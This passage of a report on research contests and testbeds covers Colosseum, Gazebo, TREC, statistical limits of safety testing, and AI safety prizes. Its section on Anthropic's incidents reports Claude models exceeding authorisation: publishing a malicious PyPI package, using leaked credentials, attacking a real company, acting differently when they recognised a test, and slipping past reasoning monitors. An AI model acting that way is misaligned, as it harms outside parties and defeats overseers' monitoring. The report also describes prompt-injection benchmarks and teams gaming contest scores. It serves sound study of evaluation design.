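The shortage is therefore of people who know the software well enough to judge a repair. OpenSSF and Woeste's organisation now offer to check reports and patches from these systems before they reach a project's maintainers.

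## Test facilities and evaluations that stayed in use

DARPA has helped pay for three test resources that outlasted the projects they came from. It built Colosseum, a radio emulator, for a contest that ended in 2019, and researchers now use it at a university. It paid for improvements to Gazebo, a robot simulator, for the Robotics Challenge. One of its research programmes led to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems that reached its 35th edition in 2026.

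### Colosseum: from contest to laboratory

In the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, radio networks from different teams had to work out among themselves, moment by moment, how to share the same frequencies. Nobody could repeat an outdoor test with hundreds of moving radios under identical conditions, so DARPA built an indoor emulator, Colosseum, with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and National Instruments. According to DARPA's *World's Most Powerful RF Emulator to Become National Wireless Research Asset* (2019), Colosseum has 128 real radios with two antennas each and calculates how a signal from any antenna would reach any other. This gives about 65,000 radio paths (256 × 256).

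Bonati, Johari and colleagues (2021), in *Colosseum*, explain the calculation. If x_i is the signal that radio i sends, and h_ij describes the path from radio i to radio j, then radio j receives

y_j = sum over all i of (x_i ∗ h_ij)

The asterisk stands for convolution, which here means adding up delayed and weakened copies of the signal, such as echoes from buildings. The sum covers every transmitter, so each radio also picks up interference from the others. Each path description has room for 512 delays, but Colosseum can use only four because more would take too much computing and storage. It therefore reproduces at most four arrivals of each signal, though a real street may produce more.

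A set of these path descriptions is called a scenario, and it can cover up to a square kilometre. One scenario from the contest is set in downtown Austin, where five squads of nine pedestrians move with a drone circling above each squad. The squads exchange voice messages for five minutes, add pictures and video for the next five, and then send data much faster. Researchers can compare two radio designs fairly by running both through the same 15-minute scenario.

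DARPA announced in September 2019, a month before the final, that Colosseum would move to Northeastern University in Boston through a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme. Northeastern University's *Creating the World's Most Powerful Emulator of Wireless Systems* puts the cost of building it at $20 million and the NSF's support for the move at $5 million. Later supporters include a Commerce Department innovation fund, a Pentagon research office and the O-RAN Alliance (Northeastern University, 2024), a mobile industry group that gave $200,000 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025). An undated Northeastern University brochure mentions $7.5 million in Colosseum-related grants but does not separate the cost of running the machine from the cost of research done on it.

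Northeastern opened Colosseum to outside researchers, who reserve radios through a website and load their own software onto them. Each team gets a weekly allowance of tokens for machine time. *Colosseum as a Digital Twin* (Melodia, Basagni and colleagues, 2023) reports 98 teams with more than 500 users at 65 institutions, though the figure does not measure how often each team used it. The operators have added scenarios that match real mobile phone masts in Rome, Boston and Salt Lake City. To check the emulator's accuracy, they copied an indoor radio laboratory into it and ran the same experiments in both.

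Much of the recent work concerns mobile networks assembled from different manufacturers' parts. Wireless Design Online lists Colosseum among the facilities Northeastern offers for testing commercial network products, and *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks through Digital and Physical Open* (2026) used it for large-scale emulation. Colosseum has therefore stayed in use mainly as a laboratory where users test their own designs, rather than as a venue for ranking them against one another.

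### Gazebo: a simulator with users before DARPA arrived

Gazebo lets engineers test a robot's software on a simulated robot in a simulated building or landscape. It dates from 2002. In 2012, DARPA hired the new, non-profit Open Source Robotics Foundation to adapt it for the Robotics Challenge. Popular Science's *From DARPA, A Virtual Tool To Revolutionize Robotics* reports that DARPA provided $6 million over three years, about 7 per cent of the challenge's $91.6 million budget.

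The DARPA notice, reproduced on DIY Drones, called for validated models of robots, sensors and terrain, and for better simulation of movement and contact. It required the foundation to release the software as open source and host it free for contestants. Koenig, who worked on the simulator, told Popular Science that DARPA was also paying for features the contest did not need, such as easier modelling of buildings, because it did not want the simulator to disappear afterwards.

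In June 2013, 26 teams competed entirely inside the Gazebo simulator, according to Robohub (2015), and DARPA supplied real robots to the teams with the best software. *Gazebo in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge* (2016), a set of slides, describes Gazebo as "non-competitive technology" that teams should share instead of each building their own. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had no comparable shared technology.

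The foundation took over Gazebo from Willow Garage, the robotics company that had maintained it, and later became known as Open Robotics. It describes the Robotics Challenge as the catalyst for its creation. According to the encyclopedia article *Gazebo (simulator)*, support for the original version, now called Gazebo Classic, ended in 2025 in favour of a newer version. The project has therefore outlasted the code DARPA paid to improve, and anyone rerunning the 2013 contest would probably have to convert its models or use unsupported software. There is little evidence about current users, partly because people can install open-source software without reserving time on it.

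### TREC: the same kind of test with new questions

Around 1990, researchers who designed search systems had no good way to compare them. The largest test set in common use held about 12,000 documents, and the search company DIALOG was reluctant to adopt new methods untested on large collections. According to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), DARPA asked Donna Harman, a researcher at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to assemble a larger set for its TIPSTER programme. She collected about 750,000 documents, then proposed making them public and holding a workshop where researchers could compare results. The workshop became TREC, which first took place in 1992 with about 25 organisations.

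A TREC test collection consists of documents, questions, and judgements about which documents are relevant to each question. Two standard measures are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that a system retrieves. If a collection contains 50 relevant documents and a system returns 20 documents, 15 of them relevant, the system's precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 30 per cent.

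Nobody can read 750,000 documents for every question, so TREC uses pooling, in which assessors judge only the highest-ranked results from each system, typically the first 100. A relevant document that every system ranks too low goes unnoticed, so measured recall depends partly on which systems took part. The AI Cyber Challenge had a similar difficulty with real software flaws.

TREC is divided into tracks, each testing one kind of search or a related task. The 2026 edition had seven, including one on answering questions about videos. *Call for Participation* (2026), *TRECVID 2026* (2026) and *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) describe NIST's plans for the year.

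| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 February | NIST invites organisations to take part |
| 1 April | Organisers complete the guidelines for each track |
| 6 July | Video teams receive the data for the first of two tasks |
| 10 August | Their answers are due |
| 27 September | Proposals for the 2027 tracks are due |
| About 30 September | NIST returns judgements and scores |
| From 16 November | Teams meet to discuss results and failures |

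Teams run their own systems and submit the output, which keeps the evaluation cheap but gives NIST less control than DARPA had over the sealed machines in its software contests. The incentive to cheat is also smaller, since TREC's listed costs include no prizes and participants may not use their results in advertising.

New questions keep teams from preparing answers but make scores from different years hard to compare. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* explains that the video search track therefore used a fixed set of questions alongside new ones from 2022 to 2025. Researchers have also run successive systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. DARPA made no such comparison between the two rounds of the AI Cyber Challenge.

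Judging is the hardest part to sustain. NIST has often hired former intelligence analysts to assess results, and a genetics track needed a separate NSF grant to pay for biologists. For 2027, organisers must propose a way to judge the answers without NIST's resources. They may use automatic judging but must explain how they will check it, and NIST still considers it a research topic rather than accepted practice. One 2026 track tests language models as judges by comparing their assessments with those of humans.

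Existing tracks must also reapply every year, and a new track usually replaces an old one. This lets TREC drop tests that have lost their value. However, Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s because its collections were by then much smaller than those of search companies.

### The 2010 estimate of TREC's benefits

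NIST commissioned the study by Rowe and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research institute RTI International. They first considered asking researchers how much time and money TREC had saved them, but many could not guess what they would have done without it. They instead used contingent valuation, a method of asking people directly how much they value something that has no market price.

The survey showed each respondent a sum and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much to their organisation's research. It raised the sum after a "yes" and lowered it after a "no". The formula was

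sum = (M + N × V × P) × years of use

M is the membership fee for a data consortium, assumed to be $20,000 for universities and $200,000 for companies. N is the number of researchers the respondent could speak for, and V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. P started at 50 per cent and could range from zero to 1,000 per cent. A respondent from a company with ten researchers and five years of use would first see (200,000 + 10 × 146,000 × 0.5) × 5, or about $4.7 million. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that a starting figure can influence the answers, but they chose this method because others need larger samples.

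| 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars | As reported by respondents | Extended to other US organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105.1 million | $153.0 million |
| Costs | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Benefits, discounted to 1991 at 7% a year | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs, discounted in the same way | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Discounted benefits per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

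The costs were $29.0 million to run the programme and about $1 million in travel and fees for participants. One passage in the study gives the programme's cost as $41.7 million, but the itemised amounts add up to $29.0 million.

NIST slides quote the result as "at least $3.35 to $5.07" for every dollar, which makes it sound more certain than it is. Rowe and colleagues received 404 survey responses and used the 93 from people who worked for US organisations. Only 28 of those people worked for companies, but their answers accounted for $90.2 million of the $105.1 million in reported benefits. The researchers recruited partly through TREC's own mailing list, and 83 per cent of the 93 had attended a TREC workshop. The study also assumed that nobody else would have set up a similar programme in 18 years.

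The totals are lower than they might have been because they leave out any benefit to people who use search engines. Rowe and colleagues thought the available estimates of that benefit too subjective. Even if the reported benefits were three times too high, the corrected figure would still cover the costs. TREC was therefore probably worth the money, but the ratio mostly measures how highly a small group of users valued it.

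### Conditions for lasting

| | Colosseum | Gazebo | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner afterwards | Northeastern University | Open Source Robotics Foundation, later Open Robotics | NIST |
| Continuing money | $5 million from the NSF, then various grants | $6 million from DARPA over three years, later budget unclear | About $1.5 million a year from 1991 to 2009 |
| Open interfaces | Users load their own radio software | Open-source code that accepts different physics engines | Public test collections and scoring programs |
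| New test material | New scenarios | New robot and building models | New questions every year |
| Regular scored comparison | Not its main use | Not its main use | Yes |

In each case, an organisation with its own reasons to keep the facility or evaluation running took responsibility for it early. DARPA had settled Colosseum's future before the final, but the AI Cyber Challenge's cloud environment closed after that competition ended.

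An evaluation can run for many years without a large budget. Nineteen years of TREC cost about as much as the prizes in the AI Cyber Challenge, before adjusting for inflation since 2009. DARPA supplied a fifth of TREC's money and nothing from 2003 to 2008, when NIST and other agencies, including intelligence agencies, paid for most of it. The failure of an earlier proposal suggests how much funding mattered. In 1975 the British researchers Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a large shared test collection, and Spärck Jones devised the pooling method that TREC later used, but nobody paid for the collection and it was never built.

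Open interfaces let outsiders use a testbed for purposes its builders had not planned, but openness alone does not keep a test current. A scored comparison needs material that the systems have not seen, so someone has to prepare new material each time. The Cyber Grand Challenge programs are free to download, but nobody replaces them with new ones. Colosseum and Gazebo need new scenarios less, because an engineer developing a radio or a robot can learn from a familiar one.

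Three surviving testbeds cannot establish a general rule about why testbeds last. Any testbed still in use must have somebody maintaining it, so it is unsurprising that all three have an owner. Other testbeds may have fallen out of use despite having owners, money and open interfaces, and looking only at survivors would miss them. Funders may also have adopted these three because many people already wanted them, rather than creating that demand. Gazebo had already existed for a decade, and search researchers had lacked large test collections since at least the 1970s.

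A stronger study would follow every testbed DARPA built for a challenge, including the failures, and record what arrangements existed when the contest ended. For now, the three cases are best used as a planning checklist. For tests that keep scoring new systems on unseen material, almost all of the checklist's evidence comes from TREC, where a wrong answer harms nobody during the test and assessors can usually judge relevance by reading a document.

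## Whether a contest can measure safety

When a machine in the Cyber Grand Challenge exploited a program, the referee could replay the attack and confirm that the flaw was real. But a contest cannot confirm that a program has no flaws or that a vehicle will never hit anyone, because it tests only some of the situations the system might meet.

### Why a found failure proves more than a passed test

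In 1969 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so testing a sample of them cannot prove that a program is correct. He wanted programmers to prove correctness from the program's text instead, and to write programs that kept such proofs manageable.

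*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a reply to Dijkstra, points out that testers can sometimes show a program has no bugs by trying every possible input. That works for a function with few possible inputs, but not for a system that must handle city traffic or requests in ordinary language.

The Cyber Grand Challenge final shows that a lack of failures can be misleading. Each of the 82 services contained at least one planted flaw, but the seven competing machines exploited only 20 of the services. An observer who did not know about the planted flaws might have wrongly concluded that the other 62 services were sound.

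### What a clean record rules out

Passed tests still count for something, and statistics can show how much. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For small n the approximation is too high, so the table uses the exact formula.

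| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

In 2005, five of 43 vehicles completed all three of their qualifying runs. For any one of those five, the record is compatible with a 63 per cent failure rate. If every vehicle had had an even chance on each run, about five would have completed all three by luck. But about 38 would also have completed at least one run, and only 23 did, so the vehicles clearly differed in quality. Three runs were too few to show which ones were reliable.

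The 2007 final was longer but still very short by this standard. The six finishers drove 60 miles each, or 360 miles in total. If they had done this without a failure, the result would have excluded only failure rates above about one per 120 miles, and only if all six vehicles were equally reliable. For a single vehicle, the limit is one per 20 miles. The finishers were involved in two collisions, which raises the bound for the group to about one collision per 57 miles. Even that bound is generous, because it leaves out the five vehicles that did not finish.

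In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match human drivers. The crash and injury figures below come from applying their formula to the rates they give.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without such an event needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
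| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

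Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its estimate, they had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo does not report deaths separately because the distance is still too short for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, about three people would have died in that many miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95 per cent confidence that the taxis' death rate is lower.

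These are Waymo's own figures, but independent researchers have reached similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, against 82 per cent in Waymo's longer record. Waymo's record combines many versions of its software because each version alone would have too few miles for a firm conclusion. A contest can keep the software fixed, but it then provides only a few hundred miles of data.

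Software can run trials faster than cars can drive, but not fast enough when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli examined this problem for NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using the example of a system allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years for the first failure. A system that receives only one input a day would need far less testing, about 1.3 years if each trial took a tenth of a second. But somebody also has to check whether each answer was right, which may take much longer than producing it. Team Atlanta's researchers, for example, had to read 630 patches by hand.

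Repairing failures as they appear does not solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear. The frequent failures appear first, so a long list of repairs is evidence of improvement but a poor guide to how much danger remains. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can support only fairly modest claims of reliability.

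All these calculations assume that the trials resemble actual use. The 2007 course had no pedestrians, and DARPA paused vehicles when traffic jammed, so its miles were easier in some respects than ordinary city miles. Deliberate attacks violate the assumption more seriously. Butler and Finelli explain that software faults are present from the start and that failures appear random only because inputs from the surroundings vary. An attacker who chooses the inputs may be able to trigger a one-in-a-million failure on every attempt.

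Contest organisers can concentrate on difficult situations instead of waiting for failures in ordinary use. Waymo similarly reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Such tests expose weaknesses quickly, but estimating a crash rate from the results requires knowing how often each situation occurs on the road.

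### Best performance and consistent performance

A system can succeed at nearly every task and still be too unreliable to run unsupervised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions covered 136 tasks in four versions each, and every model answered each question six times.

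Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six. Its ordinary accuracy is 83 per cent. Any four of its six answers include at least one that is correct, so its best-of-four score is 100 per cent. But only 5 of the 15 sets of four are free of mistakes, so its consistency score is 33 per cent. The strictest measure in the study requires four correct answers to each of the four versions, or 16 in all.

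| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

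About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Repeating a question reveals inconsistent answers but not how a model handles other versions of the task. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one version that caused it. A contest that sets each task once, in one form, would miss many of these failures.

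The results probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also did not measure human consistency. People answered 91 per cent of the final set's original questions correctly, but each person tried each question once and did not see the other versions. The score also depends on what counts as a failure. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strictest score by 4.4 points. A refusal to count mugs is useless but harmless, so a safety test might treat it differently. The judges in 2007 faced a similar choice when they had to decide how heavily to penalise excessive caution.

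DARPA's scoring in the AI Cyber Challenge was closer to the best-of-four measure. Its accuracy multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, has the same form as the chance that at least one of four independent tries succeeds, if each succeeds with probability r. The chance that all four succeed is r⁴, which falls much faster as r drops below 1.

| Accurate share, r | DARPA's multiplier | Chance that all four tries succeed |
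|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 24.0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |

DARPA's formula made sense for finding flaws, where one good answer can make up for several bad ones. Organisers would need a formula closer to r⁴ if a single wrong answer could injure somebody.

### Incentives to reveal or hide failures

Teams in a capability contest have good reason to show what their machines can do, but a developer whose product must pass a safety test may benefit if failures go unnoticed. Even without cheating, the developer can choose favourable conditions, fix only the faults that the test is known to cover, or withhold the information needed to interpret its record.

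US regulators require driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS identified 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles that a driver would probably have reported to the police, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Companies with good records have more reason to volunteer such figures, so the public evidence may make the industry look safer than it is. A contest can avoid this problem if the organisers keep the records and publish every run, as DARPA did with the distances of all 23 finalists in 2005.

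A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic encountered this problem while investigating four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes a simulation of the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for that incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly in roughly 30 per cent, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

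A model's statements about its surroundings are also weak evidence of why it acts. During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the record of that incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the network was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that outsiders would not see its answers.

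Some of Anthropic's monitoring programs read a model's written reasoning to look for sabotage or recklessness. The company found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A contest judged by a language model would risk the same mistake unless it also checked what the system had done.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The company has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

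### Containing the test

In each of the four incidents, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had removed the safeguards against cyberattacks that its released models have.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. That may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most reruns.

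Finding the incidents afterwards was also difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

DARPA isolated its software contests more carefully, using an air gap in 2016 and limiting access to a short list of approved services in 2025. This protects people outside the contest, but a model may more easily identify a sealed, artificial environment as a test.

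Some evaluators accept more risk to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too. Organisers who need a live network therefore need other ways to limit harm.

Clear instructions would help with some systems. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which machines the model was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 responded less to warning signs, so instructions alone are not enough. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But evaluators can't see how a run would have ended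 if a monitor interrupts it, which was also true of the emergency stops in DARPA's driving challenges.

A large contest makes containment harder because many teams bring systems that the organisers did not build. Organisers should test the isolation themselves before the contest starts and assume that a competing system will use any connection they overlook.

### Arguments for and against prizes

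The best argument for prizes in safety work is that they attract people who would not otherwise look at a system. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers tend to test for failures they have already imagined. DARPA's desert races drew outsiders such as the loudspeaker makers who developed the Velodyne lidar. But outsiders need enough access and time to find subtle failures, and the organisers have to provide these because a prize does not.

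Supporters also value paying only for results. This works well when the result is a working attack that anyone can replay, but badly when the goal is for nothing to go wrong, because the sponsor can only observe what happens during the test. The sponsor also has to pay for the test whatever the result, as DARPA did in 2004.

Contests are better suited to producing repeatable evidence. All entrants attempt the same tasks under the same rules, and outsiders can recheck the scores if the organisers publish the records. Developers of later systems can prepare for published test material, but organisers can reduce this risk by releasing only part of it. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private, so readers can see what the test is like without being able to prepare for all of it.

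A more serious objection is that prizes encourage entrants to improve whatever the scoring formula measures. Teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge deleted padding to improve their performance scores, and patches in the AI Cyber Challenge could pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Hidden and changing tests make the scoring harder to exploit, but also harder for honest teams to understand. While such tricks waste some prize money in a capability contest, they could lead people to trust a dangerous product if the contest is meant to measure safety.

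Winning can mislead the public, since the safest of ten systems may still be unsafe. DARPA dealt with this in 2007 by admitting only 11 vehicles to a final planned for 20. A safety contest could likewise set a minimum standard for its prizes and pay nobody if no entrant met it.

### Paying for a pass or for a failure

Even with a minimum standard, a system can win by luck. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of passing a test of 100 trials without a failure. If ten such systems enter, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one passes and the sponsor awards the prize, although all ten are equally likely to fail in use. A test of 1,000 trials would screen out nearly all such systems, but a system that fails 0.1 per cent of the time would again have a 37 per cent chance of passing.

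Paying for discovered failures avoids this problem, because the sponsor receives an example it can replay for each payment. It also gives people a reason to look for failures. But if nobody claims a reward, the sponsor cannot tell whether the system is safe, the searchers were weak or the reward was too small.

| | Paying for a passed test | Paying for a discovered failure |
|---|---|---|
| What a payment establishes | The system got through these trials | The system can fail in this way |
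| What no payment establishes | No entrant met the standard in this test | Nobody reported a failure that qualified |
| Who gains from finding failures | Nobody, once the test begins | The searchers |
| Likely abuse | Tuning the system to the test | Reporting one failure many times, or trivial ones |
| How the sponsor checks a claim | Inspects the whole test and its scoring | Replays one example and judges whether it matters |

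An absence of reported failures is more informative if the sponsor has planted some. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, which gives some idea of how thorough their search was. That share is a good guide to how many real flaws they missed only if real flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones.

A contest could also combine the two kinds of payment. Developers would enter systems, other teams would earn money for breaking them, and each confirmed failure would reduce the developer's prize. The AI Cyber Challenge did part of this by testing patches against rivals' crashing inputs. The organisers would have to prevent developers from entering friendly teams of attackers, a kind of collusion that also worried the designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge. The contest would also need strong attackers, or flawed systems would earn full marks for security,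 as many unpatched programs did in the Cyber Grand Challenge final.

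## Contests on AI safety: results and government proposals

AI safety contests have awarded prizes either for research ideas and new tests or for finding failures in AI models. Contests for ideas depend heavily on the judges' opinions. Software can often confirm the failures that contestants find, but these results apply only to the models tested and can be out of date within months.

### Prizes for ideas and tests

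In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make an AI model report what it knows, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Later that year, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered awards for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. From 2024 to 2025, the Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a contest that rewarded new benchmarks for AI safety.

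| | ELK prize | Inverse Scaling Prize | SafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 197 | 99 | Nearly 100 |
| Total awarded | $274,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Largest prize on offer | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Winners of the largest prize | None | None | Three |

To see the problem behind the ELK prize, suppose a thief steals a diamond and tampers with the security camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. A capable model might detect that the diamond is gone. But if its developers trained it by rewarding answers that seemed right to people, it might have learned to answer as a person watching the camera would.

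The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed known situations in which existing training methods would fail. Entrants could win $5,000 for a method that handled all of them, even if ARC then found a new situation that defeated it. The $50,000 prize was for a method that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea.

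*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC described how the main types of winning method could still fail. The judges relied on argument rather than experiments. ARC acknowledged many "fuzzy judgment calls" and said its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

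The prize did little to solve the problem, but ARC had also wanted to help newcomers understand its research well enough to contribute. Jacob Hilton, whom ARC credited for one of the proposals, was helping to run its next contest by 2026. His case alone is little evidence of how many other entrants stayed in the field.

That later contest replaces most of the judges' discretion with a number. As Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, explain, entrants write a program that receives the internal weights of a randomly generated neural network. The program must estimate the network's average output over random inputs, and the best entry has the lowest mean squared error:

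error = average of (estimate − true value)²

The simplest method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. ARC hopes that entrants will do better by analysing the weights directly. ARC doubts that running an advanced AI system on many inputs would reliably reveal the unusual situations in which the system might undermine human control, because the system might recognise that it was being tested.

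The contest is still far from that goal. Its networks are untrained, and in the first round they have only eight hidden layers of 256 units each. Entrants must stay within a limit on computation, and ARC warns that they could cheat the software that measures it. Later rounds offer at least $100,000, including a prize for ARC's favourite idea, so some of the judging is subjective. Hilton and colleagues describe ARC's earlier prizes as either "more pedagogical" or less central to its research.

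### The Inverse Scaling Prize and its unawarded tiers

In one winning entry to the Inverse Scaling Prize, models had to treat π as 462 and give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and answer 3. Researchers wanted such examples as possible evidence that training on more text encourages some kinds of bad behaviour.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a contest with up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. The organisers tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that an entrant could not win by exploiting a quirk of the public models. They also paid people to check samples of the answers.

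The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no second or grand prizes. Many tasks showed inverse scaling, but none showed convincingly enough that it would matter in the real world. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* reports that the organisers had not found the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that a grand prize required. By leaving $200,000 unspent, they avoided presenting modest findings as major ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave $49,500 to FAR AI, the research organisation behind the contest, to support it.

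The checks still missed a weakness in one winning task, which tested a simple form of logical deduction. When the organisers checked whether the answers were right, people agreed with 98.8 per cent of those sampled, but a reader of the announcement noticed that the correct answer always seemed to be "yes". A model that tended to answer "no" would therefore have looked bad at logic, so the task also needed some questions whose correct answer was "no".

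Newer models soon overcame several of the failures. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4 results for five of the 11 tasks, and the model did well on at least three. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used most of the tasks to study whether models do worse when they reason longer. Performance mostly stayed level or improved, and most models scored almost perfectly on two tasks. The study varied reasoning length, not model size, so it did not repeat the original experiment, but it shows that some of the tasks had become too easy to reveal much.

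One winning task tested whether a model would follow an instruction contained in text it was only supposed to process. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and it became the main subject of the largest contests for breaking AI systems.

### SafeBench and the later use of its winners

The Center for AI Safety gave researchers 11 months to submit benchmarks, according to its *SafeBench Competition Announcement*. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the prizes. According to the center's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how useful progress on it would be and how easily others could measure that progress. They awarded three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000.

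The first-prize winners included Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. Anthropic and the British and American AI safety institutes had used it before it won. Claude Mythos Preview solved the exercises on every attempt, so Anthropic now considers Cybench saturated, meaning it is too easy to show differences between the strongest models. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos 5.1 highlights results on other tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Because Cybench measures a dangerous ability, a perfect score is a reason for concern about a model's safety.

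AgentDojo, another first-prize winner, has lasted better. It tests AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or making payments. The material an agent reads contains a hidden instruction to do something its user did not want. AgentDojo records whether the agent obeys that instruction and whether it completes the user's task, so an agent cannot score well by refusing to do anything.

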